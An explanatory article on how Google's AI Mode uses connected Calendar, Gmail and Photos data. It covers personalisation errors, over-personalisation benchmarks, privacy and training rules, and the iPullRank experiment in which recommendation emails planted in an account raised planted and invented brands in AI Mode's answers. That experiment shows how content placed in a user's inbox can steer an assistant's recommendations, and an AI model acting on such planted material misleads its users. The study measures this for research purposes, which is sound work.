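In Venkatachary's January paper, Google published its own list of mistakes but didn't say how often each one happens. The paper is mainly about the Gemini app, but when the feature reached AI Mode, Google gave a similar warning that its systems might connect unrelated topics or misunderstand the context, according to 9to5Google.

None of Google's examples involves a calendar entry. The last column of the table is reasoning about how each mistake could arise from one.

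| Known error | Google's example | Possible calendar version |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an interest too much weight | An upcoming marathon turns a question about socks into one about running socks | A weekly yoga class turns a question about weekend trips into a list of retreats |
| Taking another person's tastes for the user's | Heavy metal tickets bought for a brother lead to concert suggestions | A child's football practice leads to suggestions of teams for the user to join |
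| Working from incomplete information | A summary of last month covers only a fraction of the user's activities | A summary of the week leaves out everything in a work calendar |
| Mixing up timelines | The model treats an upcoming application deadline as past | The model confuses this year's conference with last year's |
| Misreading relationships | The model labels a sibling as a friend | "Dinner with Alex" leads to romantic restaurants, but Alex is the user's brother |
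| Missing a major life change | The model suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | An anniversary that repeats every year leads to the same suggestion |
| Treating a transaction as a completed action | The model recommends a sequel to a book the user returned | The model assumes the user went to a concert because it was in the calendar |
| Overlooking a correction | The model suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | The model keeps planning around a class after the user says they have quit |

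Google calls the first of these errors "tunnel vision". In another of its examples, someone who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. Calendar data could make this error more likely because routine events appear so often. A weekly yoga class has 52 entries a year and a best friend's wedding has only one, but the number of entries is a poor guide to their importance.

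Anniversaries are a particular risk for calendars. A yearly event reappears with a new date until someone deletes it, so it looks like a current plan, whereas an old email about an anniversary dinner has an old date on it.

### Entries that are easy to misread

People write calendar entries for themselves and rarely explain them. "Lisbon?" on a Friday might be a trip the user is about to book or an idea from months ago. Someone waiting for a builder to confirm a visit might block out three mornings and need only one. If AI Mode treats these entries as firm plans, it will avoid times when the user is free.

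A cancelled event has the same effect if nobody removes it. This is more likely with recurring events, because a single entry can fill every Tuesday for years. Choir rehearsals may stay on the calendar in August, when the choir doesn't meet, or after the user has left the choir. If the user deletes one rehearsal, software has to apply that exception as well as the repeating rule, or it will still count the deleted rehearsal as a plan.

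AI Mode could get an event's time wrong by hours if it misreads the time zone. Suppose a user from Chicago is visiting Los Angeles and has a call at 6 pm Chicago time, which is 4 pm in Los Angeles. If AI Mode reads the call as 6 pm local time, it could recommend a 4 pm museum tour that clashes with it. All-day entries are also ambiguous, since some, like conferences, fill the day, while a birthday may not take up any time.

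A family calendar might contain a partner's dental appointment and a child's football practice alongside the user's own plans. If AI Mode can read shared calendars, it will have to work out who each entry is for and whether the user needs to be there. Football practice could mean that the user is driving or is home alone for two hours.

Sometimes the only evidence that a calendar entry is wrong is outside the calendar. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes tasks in which an unofficial source contradicts the calendar. The assistant has to look for that source without being told to and judge how much to trust it. AI Mode might find a cancellation in Gmail, but would probably miss one sent in a group chat on another company's app.

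### Why an empty slot doesn't prove that someone is free

An empty slot shows only that AI Mode found no entry for that time. The user may have agreed to something by phone, may keep work meetings in a separate account, or may have a routine they would never write down, such as the school run.

The fewer of their plans a person enters in their calendar, the less likely they are to be free when it looks empty. In a hypothetical example, someone has plans on 40 of every 100 evenings and enters half of them. Their calendar looks empty on 80 evenings, but they are free on only 60 of those, or 75%. If they enter three-quarters of their plans, 70 evenings look empty and they are free on about 86% of them. If f is the share of evenings when someone is free and e is the share of their plans that they enter, the chance that they are free on an evening that looks empty is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − e)).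 This assumes that every calendar entry is correct.

A 75% chance that the user is free is good enough for suggesting a restaurant, because the user will usually notice a clash, but not for telling a friend that the user can come to dinner. AI Mode would be more accurate if it reported that it had found nothing in the calendar instead of telling users they were free.

### Benchmarks of over-personalisation

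We found no published test of how AI Mode uses calendar data. Researchers have tested Gemini and other models on related problems, mostly using preferences and past conversations instead of calendars.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 test items about 20 users from a collection of long conversations. They compared six models with and without systems that retrieve memories of the user. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1%. Those scores cover repetitive answers and excessive agreement with the user as well as irrelevant details. The memory systems often retrieved memories even when a question had nothing to do with the user's past conversations.

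*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with two kinds of personal data. One was a profile of ten attributes, such as age, job, health and preferences, which the model always received. The other was a set of past conversations, which the system searched only if the question seemed to call for it.

The table gives Gemini's scores for leaving out irrelevant personal details, where 100 is best. The figures from Hu and colleagues are for questions unrelated to the user, answered using a simple retrieval system.

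| Study | Model | No personal data | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 98.6 | 10.7 | 21.5 |

Past conversations did much more harm in one study than in the other, probably because the system built by Wang and colleagues could skip the search. AI Mode makes a similar decision before it consults connected apps, which should protect many general questions. Google's inferences from past activity may behave more like the profile. If so, a standing assumption that the user is a runner could distort more answers than a race on the calendar that AI Mode looks up when needed.

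The scores don't show how often AI Mode makes mistakes today, because it now uses a much newer model and scores varied widely between models in the same test. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, scored 97.3 with the profile.

Personal data can also narrow a list of suggestions. Wang and colleagues asked for open-ended advice on behalf of 50 invented people and checked how many of the useful options each answer included. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 71.3% of them when given no personal data and 22.1% when given both kinds of personal data. A user can reject a poor suggestion for the weekend but won't know about a good one that AI Mode left out.

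Models may over-personalise even when they can tell that a preference doesn't apply. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open-weight models. The model correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that didn't apply when asked only to judge them, but used those same preferences heavily when asked to write the answer, scoring 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. Across the models tested, adding an instruction to write an answer afterwards made a model more inclined to judge that a preference applied.

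An explicit check helped in both studies. When Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether the personal data was necessary, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but the share of useful options it included rose only from 22.1% to 36.3%. When Jang and colleagues had Gemma label each preference before answering, its leakage score fell to 1.83, but it also used relevant preferences less. Google hasn't disclosed whether AI Mode runs a check like this on each fact it retrieves.

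### Tests with outdated and conflicting information

A system can also use a relevant fact that is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a fact has changed when the user doesn't point it out. In some of the 400 scenarios, a later remark concerned the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the remark affected the fact indirectly, as when someone who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The conversations containing these remarks were up to 150,000 tokens long.

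Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model, with 55.2% overall. Its score depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Type of question | Same fact changed | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact is still true | 92% | 69% |
| Needs the current fact but mentions neither version | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes the old fact is still true | 30% | 14% |

People often build assumptions into questions about their plans. "What should I bring to choir on Tuesday?" assumes that the user still goes to choir. If asked directly whether the user still goes, AI Mode might recognise that they had left, yet it might still answer the original question with a list of sheet music. Calendars should be somewhat easier for it to handle than conversations, because entries have dates and users can delete them, but an old recurring event would pose much the same problem.

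A calendar is also a weak record of what someone did. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) uses 480 fictional people, each with five sources covering the same 30 days. The sources include self-reports, activity logs and a planner that tended to overstate what the person would do. The best prompted model answered 70.0% of questions correctly, compared with 80.3% for a statistical method that had learned each source's errors from examples. Describing each source's bias to the models raised their accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points.

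The models could decline to answer when the evidence was too weak, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less than 2% of the time. If AI Mode is similar, a user who asks how often they went to the gym last month may get a confident count of the visits they planned.

*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on about four years of real emails, photos and videos. Some questions required a model to choose between a hotel booking and a later invoice with a different price. Every memory system scored below 20% on the hardest questions. When the researchers supplied the correct items, the small model that wrote the answers scored up to 47.3%, so much of the difficulty was in finding those items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.3% with the correct items, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented all its mistakes.

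The closest test to reading a calendar is in *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks. Eight configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models each passed between 8.3% and 25% of its calendar-reading tasks. The scores are all multiples of about 8.3, which suggests that there were only about a dozen tasks. In Styles and Miller's simulated workplace, the best model completed nearly every task, so results for office assistants depend greatly on the test.

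### Correcting a personalised answer

Google advises users to send a correction. A user could write, "I've left the choir, so Tuesday is free," and AI Mode should revise its answer. But the choir would still be in the calendar, and the system might overlook the correction later. Venkatachary writes that this often happens with more ambiguous prompts, so it helps to name the event and the day. Deleting the recurring event is probably more reliable because it removes the source of the mistake, although the change may not affect answers right away.

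"Try without personalization" is less precise, because it can't keep the race in Saturday's dinner plans while removing it from a question about socks. Comparing the answers with and without personalisation may not reveal much either. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google’s AI Mode Checking For Personalized Information* describes a test with the query "best baseball team", in which the two answers were nearly the same. The personalised one had some extra history, and one ranked the teams in a table while the other used paragraphs. Differences that small could arise just because AI Mode wrote the answer twice.

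The Gemini app also lets users turn Personal Intelligence off during a chat. According to Google's help page for the app, Gemini can still use earlier parts of that chat as context, so a personal detail that has already come up may keep affecting the answers. If AI Mode works the same way, starting a new conversation would be a better way to remove an unwanted detail.

Users can also give an answer a thumbs down. Google uses this feedback to find problems and improve the feature, but it hasn't promised that a thumbs down will change the same user's next answer. Someone who needs a restaurant tonight should also send a follow-up message.

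The "Personalization" icon that Google promised in November should make some mistakes easier to diagnose, but no report of its arrival had turned up by 5 December.

The icon should help most when AI Mode uses a fact that is wrong or irrelevant. A user who sees the half marathon listed under sock recommendations can tell AI Mode to leave it out. The icon will be less useful when AI Mode misses an entry, because the list shows only the context AI Mode used. The user would have to remember the event and notice that it was missing from the list.

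## Why the same question can get different answers

Two people can ask AI Mode the same question and get different answers without either being wrong. For example, someone with a 7 pm appointment needs different dinner advice from someone with a free evening. Calendar data is one more reason their answers can differ, which helps both of them but makes it harder for anyone else to find out what Google tells people.

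### Interests and circumstances

AI Mode can tailor an answer to a person's interests, such as a taste for Thai food, or to their circumstances, such as being across town until 8 pm. Gmail and Photos mostly supply evidence of interests, while Calendar mainly supplies circumstances.

Interests tend to last, so if AI Mode learns that someone buys one brand of shoe, that could affect answers for years. Circumstances are temporary, so the same person could ask about dinner on Tuesday and Wednesday and get different restaurants because they have an appointment only on Tuesday. Circumstances are also easier to check, because most people know whether they are busy at 7 but may not be sure whether they prefer a brand or have just bought it twice.

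Some data shows both a user's plans and their preferences. In Google's example of a shopper looking for a coat, Gmail could supply the travel date and the shopper's favourite brands. A weekly yoga class in Google Calendar shows that the user is busy for that hour and suggests that they like yoga.

Search results varied by location long before Personal Intelligence. Garrett Sussman, marketing director at the search marketing agency iPullRank, makes this point in BuzzStream's *Personalization in AI Results with Garrett Sussman (iPullRank)*, saying that nobody expects a search from Virginia to find the same pizza place as a search from Connecticut.

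### Random variation

AI answers also vary when nothing about the user has changed. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a company that tracks AI answers, ran 2,961 prompts to see how often AI tools repeated their recommendations. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT or Google's AI in Search had less than a 1 in 100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice. The same list in the same order appeared less than 1 in 1,000 times.

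Two friends who ask the same question and get different restaurant suggestions can't conclude that their calendars caused the difference. To detect personalization, a researcher has to ask each question many times and compare the results with those from an account that lacks the personal data.

### The iPullRank experiment

Sussman, Tandoh and Dombrowski (2026) made this comparison for Gmail and Photos in *Your Inbox Might Be the Next AI Search Signal*. They used three Google accounts: a new one not connected to Personal Intelligence, which served as the control; a new one that was connected; and Sussman's own, with years of real history.

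The team asked each account for recommendations in eight categories, using six types of prompt per category. Five types asked for the best products right now, the best for a particular use, three recommendations, the safest choices and the most reliable ones. The sixth was specific to the category. The team entered the prompts by hand and used a script to extract the brands, their positions and the cited links.

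The study collected 1,922 AI Mode responses between 30 March and 15 April 2026. Running all 48 prompts on three accounts produces 144 responses, so the total equals a little over 13 full rounds in 17 days.

Partway through, the team planted brands in the connected account. Some appeared in short emails recommending them, and others in pictures added to Google Photos. The team also invented a brand for each category and recommended it by email.

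| Category | Real brand in email | Brand in photo | Invented brand in email | Overall response to planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machines | Ratio | Jura | Brewform | Stronger |
| Hoodies | Uniqlo | Russell Athletic | Greyfen Apparel | Stronger |
| Running shoes | Salomon | Enko | Velstride | Stronger |
| Smartphones | Sonim | Unihertz | Ironclad Mobile | Stronger |
| Banks | Truist | PNC Bank | HarborTrust | Weaker |
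| Productivity tools | TickTick | Things 3 | Kavro | Weaker |
| Streaming services | Tubi | Philo | Streamwell | Weaker |
| Search marketing agencies | RevenueZen | Previsible | Northpeak SEO | Weaker |

In the connected account, the share of responses containing a planted brand rose from 23.9% to 66.8%. In the control account, it fell from 21.9% to 18.9%.

The team subtracted the control account's change from the connected account's change, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is 42.9 − (−3.0) = 45.9 points, which they round to 46. The subtraction is meant to remove changes that affected both accounts, such as a new version of AI Mode. The planted brands also moved up the lists:

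| Where a planted brand appeared | Connected account, before | Connected account, after | Change | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the response | 23.9% | 66.8% | +42.9 points | +45.9 points |
| First ten brands | 17.7% | 54.6% | +36.9 points | +42.8 points |
| First three brands | 4.5% | 24.9% | +20.4 points | +23.1 points |

Brands planted by email appeared in 53.6% of responses, compared with 10.5% for brands planted in photos. Jura coffee machines were the only clear success for photos. Sussman told BuzzStream that AI Mode began recommending Salomon shoes almost immediately after the email, cited the message and included the line "your friend Garrett likes it".

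The invented brands appeared in 35.7% of relevant responses, compared with 55.8% for real brands planted by email. AI Mode never cited a web page for an invented brand, since none existed. For real brands, it still relied heavily on the web. Search Engine Journal's *Gmail Content Shows Brand Visibility Boost In AI Mode* reports that other brands' websites made up about 49% of the sources.

The wording of the question mattered too. Effects were often largest for prompts that asked for three recommendations and less consistent for "best right now" prompts. Results also varied within categories. Salomon gained a lot, but Enko, the running-shoe brand in the photos, didn't change. Philo appeared less often after the team planted it.

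In Sussman's own account, AI Mode responded to a request for a hoodie by finding receipts for four from Aviator Nation and recommending more from the same brand. It also recommended productivity tools from a three-month-old newsletter that Sussman had never opened. But for the same brands, the planted messages often had a larger effect than real history. Sussman and colleagues think this is because the messages were recent and focused, whereas a real inbox is full of old purchases and conflicting signals.

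### How much the experiment can show

The invented brands are the best evidence that AI Mode used the emails. It had no other obvious source for the name of a coffee machine called Brewform, so random variation is a poor explanation for why the name appeared. The connected account's answers were also similar to the control's until the emails were planted, and then diverged.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The test used only one connected account and one control, so the 1,922 responses are repeated measurements of a few accounts, not responses from 1,922 independent users. Asking the connected account another 600 questions would give a better estimate of how that account behaves, but wouldn't show how much other people's accounts differ. The team reports that the increase was statistically significant, which supports a real change in this account but doesn't establish that the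 average user would see a change of 46 points.

The accounts may have differed in other ways. According to Google's April help page, people had to turn on saved activity and personalised search before connecting apps, and the team doesn't say whether the control account had the same settings. Earlier questions could also have affected later answers. If AI Mode had access to its Monday recommendation of Salomon, it might have been more likely to recommend Salomon on Tuesday, even without consulting the email again.

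It is also unclear whether the control received the email. The write-up describes planting brands in the connected account, but Sussman told BuzzStream that the email went to all three accounts. If it did, the comparison is stronger, because the control had the same email and lacked only the connection that would let AI Mode read it.

The comparison between email and photos is weaker than the percentages suggest because the team used different brands for each. Uniqlo and Tubi are well known and might appear in many answers anyway. The published figures don't include how often the email brands and the photo brands each appeared before the planting, so some of the gap between 53.6% and 10.5% could have existed already.

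The emails were also unusually easy for the system to use, because each named a product and gave a reason to choose it, and the account held almost no competing mail. Most real messages, such as receipts and delivery notices, are less direct.

The researchers had a commercial interest in the subject because iPullRank advises companies on how to appear in search results. The figures may still be right, and the team was open about many of the limits, but an independent group should repeat the work before anyone relies on its estimate.

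Calendar was not part of the test. Sussman told BuzzStream that it was "technically connected" but never appeared in an answer, and suggested the reason was that no trips were planned at the time. A simpler explanation is that Google didn't release the Calendar connection for AI Mode until July, three months after the team finished collecting data.

### Related tests

No replication of the iPullRank experiment has turned up. Two later studies examined the same general question in other systems, with more data or tighter controls.

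Profound, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, collected 71,147 responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2026. It added a fact about the user to each prompt, such as "I am in my 30s". Two answers to the same prompt shared about 40% of their brands when the kind of user was the same, and about 25% when it was different.

The personal detail caused the 15-point drop. But even when the detail was the same, about 60% of the brands didn't match, so random variation accounted for much of the difference between any two answers. Profound typed the personal details into the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether a system would find them in a connected app.

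In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had much more control over what the models saw. In 3,000 trials, six OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the US midterm elections, always using the same ten search results for each question. Hagar gave the models a one-sentence memory about the user and compared each answer with one written without it, with the search results in the same order for both.

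A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, which suggests that the memory's content mattered, not just its presence. Memories of the user's occupation, which might hint at their politics, had no significant effect either.

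These results fit the iPullRank finding that a direct recommendation can have a large effect, but its 46-point figure may not apply to Calendar. A calendar entry like "Run with Priya, 7 am" doesn't recommend a shoe. A model would have to infer an interest from it, as Hagar's models would have had to infer politics from a job. Calendar could still have a large effect on suggested times, because appointments directly limit when someone is free.

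### An experiment for Calendar

A test of Calendar's effect should measure times and places, because counting brands could miss most of it. For example, 20 volunteers in the United States could connect their calendars and take part on 20 evenings each. On ten randomly chosen evenings, the researchers would add an appointment across town from 7 to 8 pm. On the other ten, they would add something irrelevant, such as a midday reminder to water a houseplant. At 5 pm, each volunteer would open a new conversation and ask, "Where and when should I have dinner tonight?"

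Someone who doesn't know which entry the researchers added then checks whether the answer would clash with the appointment. If 60% of answers clash on evenings with the houseplant entry and 20% clash on evenings with the appointment entry, Calendar has reduced clashes by 40 percentage points.

The researchers would calculate this difference for each volunteer and analyse the 20 differences, because the volunteers are the independent cases. If the differences had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 25/√20, or about 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 28 to 52 points. Adding volunteers would generally narrow the interval more than asking the same ones more questions.

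On a few extra evenings, the volunteers could disconnect Calendar and type the appointment into the question. If clashes then fell from 20% to 5%, the difference would measure how much accuracy AI Mode loses when it has to find the appointment itself.

The volunteers could also ask which kettle to buy. The recommended brands should vary no more between an appointment evening and a houseplant evening than between two houseplant evenings. If they varied more, the appointment would be affecting an unrelated answer.

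### The case for individual answers

Google starts its argument by noting that a short question leaves things out. In its January announcement, Google wrote that the best search experience combines the world's knowledge with "insights that are uniquely relevant to you". Its March post added that people could get help without having to supply all the context. This is convincing for a question about dinner, because an answer that ignores the calendar assumes the user is free, which is wrong for anyone with plans.

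The premise is weaker for other questions. Whether a bank is safe depends very little on who is asking. Which of its accounts is suitable may depend on the user's income, but neither answer depends on the user's plans for the evening.

AI Mode also has to recognise which personal facts matter. The over-personalisation benchmarks show that current models often fail at this, so a personalised answer can be worse than a general one. Better models could reduce this problem.

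Google's remaining premise is that users have agreed to personalization and can change their minds. That is a good reply to users who dislike tailored answers, but it doesn't help a restaurant owner, journalist or researcher who wants to know what other people see.

### The case for shared answers

The opposing argument is that when people can't look at the same result, they can't easily compare answers, outsiders can't audit them, and someone harmed by an answer may have no way to contest it. Search Engine Journal made a version of this point when Calendar launched, writing that there would be "no single result to verify", only a range of answers.

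This assumes that people once got the same results. That was largely true of traditional search engines, where audits found relatively limited personalisation, as Hagar notes. The assumption is much weaker for AI answers, because SparkToro's lists almost never matched even without connected apps.

Random variation in answers is easier to study than tailoring to the user. A researcher can ask a question 100 times and describe what anyone is likely to see, as long as the answers vary only by chance. If the answers depend on the user's calendar, the results describe only people with similar plans.

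Researchers who audit search engines often try to remove personalisation. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined results for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, collected without signing in to a Google account. Signed-out results are easier to compare, but they don't show how Google tailors answers to a particular user. This limitation matters more now that Google is tailoring AI Overviews as well as AI Mode.

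Researchers could instead use browsing data from volunteers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used such data to study when AI Overviews appear and how people respond. A similar study of AI Mode could include the tailored answers people get. But to explain a difference caused by Calendar, researchers would also need to see the volunteers' calendars, which many people would refuse to share.

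Users can contest an answer more easily than the businesses it leaves out, because they can correct their own calendars. If AI Mode leaves out a restaurant because it closes at 8, the restaurant's owner can't see the appointment that made the closing time matter, and for privacy reasons shouldn't be able to.

This matters more for questions about elections than for questions about dinner, because society has a stronger interest in checking the answers. In Hagar's experiment, models cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory more often when given a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The average increase was 6.3 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between models, and the OpenAI models never cited those articles.

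Tailoring answers to a person's circumstances is generally easier to defend than tailoring them to a person's interests. AI Mode can explain a late booking with one checkable fact, "you have an appointment until 8", and a friend who got a different answer will understand why. An inferred taste or political leaning is harder to state and more likely to be wrong. Calendar data can still raise this problem, because an entry for a political party meeting or a religious service can indicate a person's beliefs as well as their availability.

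### What search marketers can measure

For years search marketers have used rank trackers, programs that enter a fixed set of searches and record where a website appears. A tracker can enter the same questions into AI Mode, but it doesn't have access to the inboxes and calendars of a company's customers.

Gabe writes in *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode* that tracking tools cannot capture answers tailored to a real user's account. Momentic's *Google makes Personal Intelligence free in AI Mode and Gemini* adds that people may type less detail when the system already has the context. A marketer could therefore test a customer's exact query, such as "dinner tonight", and still miss most of what shaped the customer's answer.

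Suppose a restaurant that serves late appears in 10% of answers for people with a free evening and 50% of answers for people who are busy until 8. If one user in ten is busy until 8 and the rest are free, the restaurant appears in 14% of answers overall. A tracker using an account with an empty calendar would measure 10%, and repeating the search wouldn't correct the error.

Even without personalisation, a brand's exact position in an AI answer means little. Search Engine Land, reporting on the SparkToro research, suggests counting how often a brand appears across many prompts and runs. Fishkin still wants to know how many runs are enough, and whether automated requests get the same answers as real users.

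Google provides some of the missing data. In June 2026, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate AI reports in Google's free tool for website owners. The reports show how many times a link to the site appeared in an AI feature (impressions), broken down by page, country, device and date.

In *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, Schwartz (2026) reports that on 1 December Google began adding clicks, the share of impressions that led to a click, and groups of similar queries. Google withholds individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique.

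Unlike a tracker, these reports record links that real people saw. In the restaurant example, they could capture the extra appearances for people who were busy until 8. But no breakdown Google has described separates answers that used Personal Intelligence from those that didn't, so the owner would see more impressions without learning that calendars had caused them.

*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) recommends comparing the new figures with a tracking tool's estimates. A mismatch is a reason to check whether the tool's prompts resemble what people ask, though it doesn't prove that the tool is wrong. Trackers are still useful for finding mentions without links and for following competitors. For now, companies must compare the figures by hand because Google hasn't made the AI data available through the connection that other software uses to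 collect Search Console data.

Advertisers face a related problem. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* that data from connected apps can also affect the ads in AI Mode.

Tailored answers are likely to become more common. In November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* that Google was showing pop-ups in AI Mode that invited people to "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence". A tracker with an empty account is less able to represent what people see once they accept and connect an app.

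## What a user permits and what happens to the data

Someone who accepts that invitation and connects an app gives Google several permissions at once. AI Mode can fetch data from the app to answer a question, and Google's other Search services can access the data too. Google can train its models on some of what AI Mode fetches, and human reviewers can read some of it. Since October 2026, connected data can also affect the ads the person sees.

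Suppose a user has the calendar entry "Fertility clinic with Dana, 3 pm" and asks AI Mode when they are free on Thursday. The user presumably expects AI Mode to read the entry, but may not expect a reviewer to read it or Google to keep a copy after they delete it.

Google's April help page on connecting apps to Search explains access, training and review. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes the page as it stood on 1 November, when it had much the same rules and also an answer about ads. The anoni.net community is based in Taiwan and writes about tracking and personal data.

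### The settings involved

Several settings determine what AI Mode can do with a calendar, and they are on different pages of a user's account.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Search Services History | Whether Google saves the user's activity in Search services, including AI Mode's answers |
| Personalized Recommendations | Whether Search services tailor results, feeds and AI answers |
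| Connected Content Apps | Whether Search services can get data from Workspace and Photos |
| Smart features in other Google products | A Gmail setting that Google tells users to turn on for more personalised answers |
| Personalized ads | Whether ads can draw on the user's activity |

The first two settings are new. Until mid-2026, their functions were part of Web & App Activity and Search Personalization, and in April users needed both of those on before they could connect an app. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new settings are based on each user's most recent choices. Users who had both old settings on now have both new ones on, while those who saved their activity but had turned off Search Personalization have only the history setting on.

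Google is replacing the old settings gradually, so some accounts may still have them. It is unclear whether a user still needs saved history to keep an app connected. If so, turning off history to avoid AI training will also disconnect Calendar.

### Whether Gmail users agreed to Calendar

Google hasn't made clear whether it asked for permission again from people who had already connected Gmail before it added Calendar in July. The April help page treats Workspace as one connection. According to a note on the page, connecting Workspace lets Search services access it, "starting with Gmail, and later including others like Calendar and Drive". By that wording, a user who connected Gmail in April had already agreed to Calendar.

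Instructions published after the Calendar launch also suggest that Calendar has no switch of its own. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) and *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026) tell readers to disconnect "Google Workspace" and "Google Photos", with no separate step for Calendar. But both articles are about Gmail and Photos, and Sood and Shah may have used accounts in countries without the Calendar connection.

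The Workspace switch may have covered Calendar before AI Mode could use it, which would also explain Sussman's remark that Calendar was "technically connected" during the iPullRank experiment. But in Newsroom America's November instructions, users open Connected Apps and choose which apps to link, so each app may now have its own switch.

A user in the United States who connected Gmail before July can check whether that permission now covers Calendar by asking AI Mode what is on their calendar tomorrow. If they never connected Calendar and AI Mode answers correctly, the Gmail permission probably carried over.

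The April note covers only "access" and doesn't mention adding events. A person might be happy for Search to read their calendar but still want Google to ask before letting it add events. Similarly, someone who connected Workspace so that AI Mode could find restaurant bookings may not want it to read their tax documents in Drive.

### Access across Search services

Connecting an app for AI Mode also gives the other Search services permission to access it. These are Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels, Translate and the rest of Google Search, including Discover, the feed of recommended articles in the Google app. The April instructions don't describe a way to connect Calendar to AI Mode alone.

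Some Google services may not use a calendar even when the user has permitted access to it. Google hasn't announced that Discover or Translate reads calendar entries, and it's hard to see why Translate would need to. Maps has a more obvious use for them, because many events have an address.

AI Mode answers a question the user has asked, usually when they are ready to read the answer, while Discover shows articles without being asked. If Discover used the clinic appointment to choose articles, someone glancing at the user's phone could learn about the treatment. Google says it aims to avoid unprompted assumptions about health, which should prevent this, but a user who dislikes the risk can't exclude Discover without disconnecting the app.

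### Training on a one-line entry

Search services train generative AI models on users' questions, the answers, and information about how the model produced those answers. They also train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search uses to answer questions. Google says they do not train the models "directly" on a user's Gmail inbox, Drive, Calendar or other Workspace apps.

An excerpt of the clinic entry might be "Fertility clinic, 3 pm". A summary might be "medical appointment on Thursday afternoon", and an inference might be that the user and Dana are trying to have a baby. The inference is the most revealing, although it isn't written anywhere in the calendar.

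Google says that when an email or file is short or especially relevant, the summary "may just be the email or file". Google doesn't mention calendar events there, but most events are shorter than most emails, so the same probably applies to them.

Here is how the entry could become training data:

1. The user asks AI Mode when they are free on Thursday.
2. AI Mode fetches Thursday's events, including the clinic appointment.
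3. It answers that the user is free except for the fertility clinic at 3 pm.
4. Google selects the exchange for training, which could include both the fetched entry and the answer that repeats it.

If AI Mode had answered only "You're busy at 3", the title could still be in the material it fetched.

Training on one relevant sentence from a long email is different from training on the whole message, but with a one-line calendar entry there may be no difference. The rule does protect entries that AI Mode never uses. For example, someone who adds ten events a week has 520 a year. If they ask two questions a week and each fetches three events that weren't fetched before, AI Mode uses 312 of them, or 60%. If they ask one question a month, it uses 36, or about 7%.

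When a user adds an event through AI Mode, the request itself also gives Google the event's details. A request such as "put the fertility clinic in my calendar for Thursday at 3" is a Search query like any other, so Google can train on it even if AI Mode never reads the calendar entry again.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, rather than storing the calendar entry in a list that the model can look up. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, especially ones that appear many times, so a model could repeat one person's appointment, though the chance is probably very small.

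Google advises people not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training. Almost every calendar contains personal information, so a user who objects to this kind of training and follows the advice literally wouldn't connect Calendar.

### Human review and the removal of personal details

Human reviewers see some of the connected-app data that AI Mode processes. Some reviewers work for outside companies, and Google calls them "trained service providers". Reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. They may see the user's question, the answer, and any summaries, excerpts or inferences used to produce it.

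A reviewer sometimes needs the personal data to judge an answer. If an AI Mode answer listed the user's Thursday as completely free, the reviewer would need to see the 3 pm appointment to know that the answer was wrong.

Google treats photos more cautiously than text. Reviewers don't look at photos in a connected library except in cases of abuse or harm, or when the user submits feedback. The April page has no similar restriction for short emails, and Google hasn't announced one for calendar entries.

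Google says that before service providers review an exchange, it takes steps such as disconnecting the exchange from the user's account and reducing the personal information in it. It makes an exception for cases of abuse or harm. The promise refers only to service providers, so it doesn't clearly cover review by Google's own staff.

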